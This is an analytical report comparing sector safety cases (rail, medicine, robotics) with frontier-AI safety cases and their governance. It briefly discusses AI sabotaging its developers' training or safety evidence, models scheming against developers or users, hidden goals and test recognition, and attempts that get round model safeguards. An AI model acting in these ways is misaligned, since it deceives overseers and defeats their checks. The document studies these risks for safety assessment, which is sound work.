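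Frontier developers also worry that a model may pursue goals they did not intend. Anthropic considers whether AI working inside an AI company could sabotage the training of later models or the evidence about their safety. This risk does not arise with an obstacle detector, which may misidentify a fallen tree but cannot change its own test results.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Sector engineers may have to show that a dangerous failure happens less than once in a million hours or operations. When McDermid and colleagues looked at frontier models, attempts to get round the models' safeguards succeeded tens of percent of the time in some tests. They acknowledge that the two figures are not directly comparable, because the harm depends on what the model is used for. A successful attempt may produce only a rude poem, or it may help a criminal.

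Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) states its main claims in words, for example that undetected severe, pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Words may be more honest than a number nobody can justify, but they leave a lot of room for interpretation. Some people would call both a 1 in 50 risk and a 1 in 5,000 risk very unlikely. If ten developers each ran a 1 in 50 risk of a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 18%. At 1 in 5,000 each, it would be 0.2%.

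A sector regulator can reject a company's judgement about risk, but under Anthropic's policy the chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer usually decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. Anthropic must get a full outside review if a risk report covers models that have crossed the AI research threshold and its public version leaves out information that an outside researcher would need. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to oversee the company, can also require a review of all or part of a report, though that review may be private. In a public review, the reviewers may publish their disagreements, but the company still makes the decision. Anthropic accepts that third parties would ideally make these judgements for the whole industry.

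Competition also affects Anthropic's promises. The company originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Since February 2026, its commitments to delay have depended partly on what other developers are doing. The company argues that if only careful developers stop, the least careful will set the pace. It may also consider the risk from competitors' models when it justifies its own, but the board and the trust must then approve the decision.

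European railway companies can also justify a new system by comparing it with an existing one, but only if people have already accepted the existing system's risk. No public authority has accepted the risk from a rival's frontier model in the same way.

Established regulators also have a much longer history. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces British safety cases to the nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965 after the Windscale fire. Britain extended them to offshore oil after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and to tall residential buildings after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. Frontier AI laws are recent and partly follow frameworks that developers wrote. GovAI describes those frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

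In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls for stronger laws and sets out principles for them. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, these would make outside testing compulsory and let regulators block a model's release or even its training. Drug regulators have long been able to keep a medicine off the market.

The contrast is smaller in practice, because sector regulation also has gaps. British law sets no target crash rate for automated cars, mobile operators can usually let AI control their cells without approval, and TORTUS AI classified its own product. But a car maker or a hospital supplier still has to deal with an authority that knows the sector and has powers over it.

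### The BIG argument

In their BIG argument, Ibrahim Habli, Richard Hawkins and colleagues try to bring both kinds of safety work into one safety case with four linked parts. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded, meaning that the case should weigh safety against values such as privacy, connect technical evidence to the people and organisations around the system, and build on established safety practice. Habli and Hawkins also helped to write the "4+1" principles of software safety.

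- The ethics argument covers who benefits and who bears the risk. A system that puts all the risk on one group and gives it none of the benefit would fail.
- The system argument covers the hazards of the whole product, both in its intended conditions and outside them.
- The purpose-specific model argument covers an AI component with a defined job, including its requirements, data and tests.
- The general-purpose model argument covers the dangerous abilities of a frontier model and the protections against them.

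Their example of an AI that treats sepsis shows how a hazard can shape a model's training. The AI chose doses of a drug that raises blood pressure, and a sudden change in dose can be dangerous. It recommended a change of more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for doctors treating the same patients. The researchers changed the information the AI received and added a penalty to its training:

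penalty = λ × max(|change in dose| − 0.75, 0)

The penalty is zero for any change up to 0.75 and rises steadily above that, and λ sets its weight. After retraining, the AI recommended large changes in 8% of cases. A reviewer of the safety case could follow the reasoning from the danger to the patient, through the limit on dose changes, to the training method and the test result. But 8% is still more than twice the doctors' rate, so a hospital would need another safeguard.

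The general-purpose part is less developed. It takes its structure from an earlier proposal with four possible arguments: the model cannot cause a catastrophe, outside controls prevent one, the model reliably behaves as intended, or a trustworthy AI adviser assesses it as safe. McDermid and colleagues doubt the last argument because the adviser could have the same weaknesses as the model it assesses.

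Habli and colleagues also argue that people often confuse a model's abilities with the circumstances that make those abilities dangerous. A model cannot release a disease without someone who wants to do it and has the necessary materials. This distinction is useful for a model used only in a hospital, but it is less reassuring for one sold to the public, because the developer has to assume that a few of its millions of users will have bad intentions.

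None of the paper's examples follows a frontier model all the way into a finished product, which is the hardest part of joining the two approaches. The paper calls urgently for case studies and acknowledges that there is little robust evidence that safety cases work as a method of regulation. The BIG argument is a good plan for organising the evidence, but nobody has yet shown that it leads to safer decisions about frontier models.

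### A safety case that did not fit the customer

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worked through a case of this kind in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. Their invented company, RobotCorp, makes robots that share a workspace with people, and its chief executive wants an AI coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write some of the robots' software. RobotCorp already has a safety case for code written by people.

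The AI laboratory Google DeepMind had published a safety case arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, or secretly working against its developers or users. The researchers tried to use this as one part of RobotCorp's safety case, as an engineer might use a supplier's paperwork for a motor.

DeepMind's argument did not fit RobotCorp's case. It was about use inside Google and relied partly on Google's own oversight, which a customer does not receive with the model. Reviewers had taken "severe harm" to mean more than $1 billion, while RobotCorp wanted to keep losses below $10 million. A scheme that cost RobotCorp $500 million would therefore be a disaster for the company without contradicting DeepMind's claim. Several objections to the original argument also remained unanswered.

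*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that specialist reviewers could not tell whether the safety case's claims were about the language model alone or also about its memory, tools and safeguards, because the published case had no model of the system.

The researchers then changed RobotCorp's plan. They limited the AI to product code, added checks on that code and made the robots better able to withstand a bad instruction. Their safety claim applied for three months, and a new version of Gemini could not add code until the company had done a new assessment. They also postponed the decision to use the AI, so RobotCorp would decide only whether to invest in better controls and more evidence. The exercise found a real mismatch with DeepMind's safety case, but because RobotCorp is fictional, it cannot show how often real customers face the same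 problem.

### What an operator needs from its supplier

Suppose a company builds a hospital pump in which a frontier model chooses the dose of the same blood-pressure drug. The company can support some claims in its safety case itself, but depends on the model's supplier for others.

| Claim in the safety case | What the pump maker can do | What it needs from the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| The dose never exceeds a limit or changes too fast | Verify a separate controller | Nothing |
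| Losing the model does no harm | Test the fallback | Notice of planned interruptions |
| Doses within the limits suit the patient | Test the model on patient records | Evidence that it did not train on those records |
| The model in use is the one that passed the tests | Repeat some tests regularly | A fixed version, or notice of any change |
| The model behaves in use as it did in tests | Monitor its doses | Evidence about hidden goals and whether it recognises tests |
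| A second AI catches the first one's mistakes | Compare their errors | Information on whether the two models share data or origins |

With the separate controller, the operator does not have to trust the supplier to prevent overdoses. The controller does not help a patient who needs a dose of 0.5 and receives 0.1, because both doses are within the limits. An operator therefore depends less on its supplier when a simple rule can prevent more of the danger. In a mobile network, a rule that always keeps the coverage cells on prevents the worst failures. In a car, a speed limit helps, but the AI still has to judge what a wobbling cyclist will do.

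Suppliers have begun to demand such controls. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers equipment that can injure people when it acts on a model's output without human approval. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. A controller independent of the model must enforce limits on, for example, speed, force or dose. If the connection to Anthropic fails, the equipment must stop or stay in a safe state. The updated policy took effect on 12 November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?*.

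These rules are sensible and close to the simplex architecture, but they leave most of the safety work to the customer. For example, the pump maker has to choose a safe fallback. Suddenly stopping the drug can make blood pressure collapse, so it would probably be better to hold the last safe dose and call a nurse. The policy does not replace the certification of medical devices or vehicles. Anthropic can also suspend a customer it suspects of breaking the rules, so the pump maker has to plan for all its pumps losing the model at once.

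Retesting a device each time its AI model changes could be expensive. Suppose the pump maker must show that fewer than one dose in 1,000 is dangerously wrong, which takes about 3,000 test cases without such an error. If a doctor spends 20 minutes on each case, every new version requires 1,000 hours of work. A supplier that replaced its model every three months would create 4,000 hours of work a year, more than two full-time jobs. The maker could keep using the old version, but only for as long as the supplier keeps it running.

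Barrett and colleagues want frontier developers to provide the same kind of information as suppliers of other safety-critical components, including the conditions under which a safety claim holds, the known ways the model fails, and test results tied to an exact version. Standards for industrial electronics, cars and railways already have documents of this kind. The researchers knew of no frontier developer that offers a safety case its customers could use in this way.

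Suppliers can't always know how their products will be used, which limits what they can promise. McDermid and colleagues found it difficult to assess even an electric car motor without knowing the car, because a carmaker might fit one motor to each wheel or a single motor to the rear axle. A frontier model has far more possible uses, but its supplier can still identify the version, give notice of changes and describe known faults without foreseeing every use. A public funder could reasonably require this when it pays for a product built on a frontier model.

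Safety documents also need to stay current. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) explains that a safety case should run from the start of a system's development until the system is taken out of service. The pump maker gets involved long after the developer has trained the model, so it cannot produce the early evidence itself.

### Does sector funding reduce frontier risk?

ARIA originally hoped that success in ordinary industries would change how companies release frontier models. In its 2026 thesis, ARIA still expects wider benefits from open-source tools that others can build on and from examples that change what AI developers and regulators think is possible.

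The tools are the clearest link between sector safety and frontier-model safety. A program that checks proofs about railway software can also check proofs about the software that protects a frontier model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Mathur reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, so such tools would have plenty of uses. A model of fog or medicine deliveries is much less likely to help a frontier developer.

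Sector funding can also strengthen public institutions. Regulators who learn to question a safety case for a medical AI gain skills they could use elsewhere. However, a shipping regulator has neither the legal power nor the staff to deal with risks outside shipping. McDermid and colleagues suggest that national AI regulators should advise the sector regulators and watch for dangers that cross sectors, such as the booking systems for every form of transport failing at once.

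The strongest argument that sector work has a wider benefit seems to be that some of it reduces the damage a dangerous model can do, without changing the model. The AI Security Institute tests whether frontier models can help with cyberattacks, and its systemic safety work was meant to examine how vulnerable infrastructure is to such attacks. A power grid that can withstand an attack is safer whichever model the attacker uses, even a stolen one with no safeguards.

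The argument from commercial value is weaker. If a guaranteed controller saved a grid operator millions of pounds, other operators might want one. The developer of the underlying model would gain customers but have no obvious reason to restrict its public chatbot. It might even use the extra income to build more powerful models sooner. No published evidence from ARIA's pilots settles whether guarantees are profitable, let alone whether profit would change how companies release their models.

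The main objection is that protecting one application does not restrict the same model elsewhere. Suppose perfect gatekeepers covered 90% of a model's uses. If accidents were spread evenly across all uses, they would fall by 90%. But someone who wanted help with a weapon could use the unprotected 10%, so the risk from misuse might hardly fall. Gatekeepers in power grids and hospitals would also not stop a model from sabotaging research inside the company that built it.

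Public funders can work on these problems directly. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute's Alignment Project had £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, for about 60 projects on making AI act as intended, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. That is about £450,000 per project, slightly less than the average ARIA pilot. A funder concerned only with frontier risk would probably do better to fund alignment research, model-weight security or stronger infrastructure than a tool that designs clinical trials. A health service could still have good reason to fund that tool if it prevented enough mistakes in trials.
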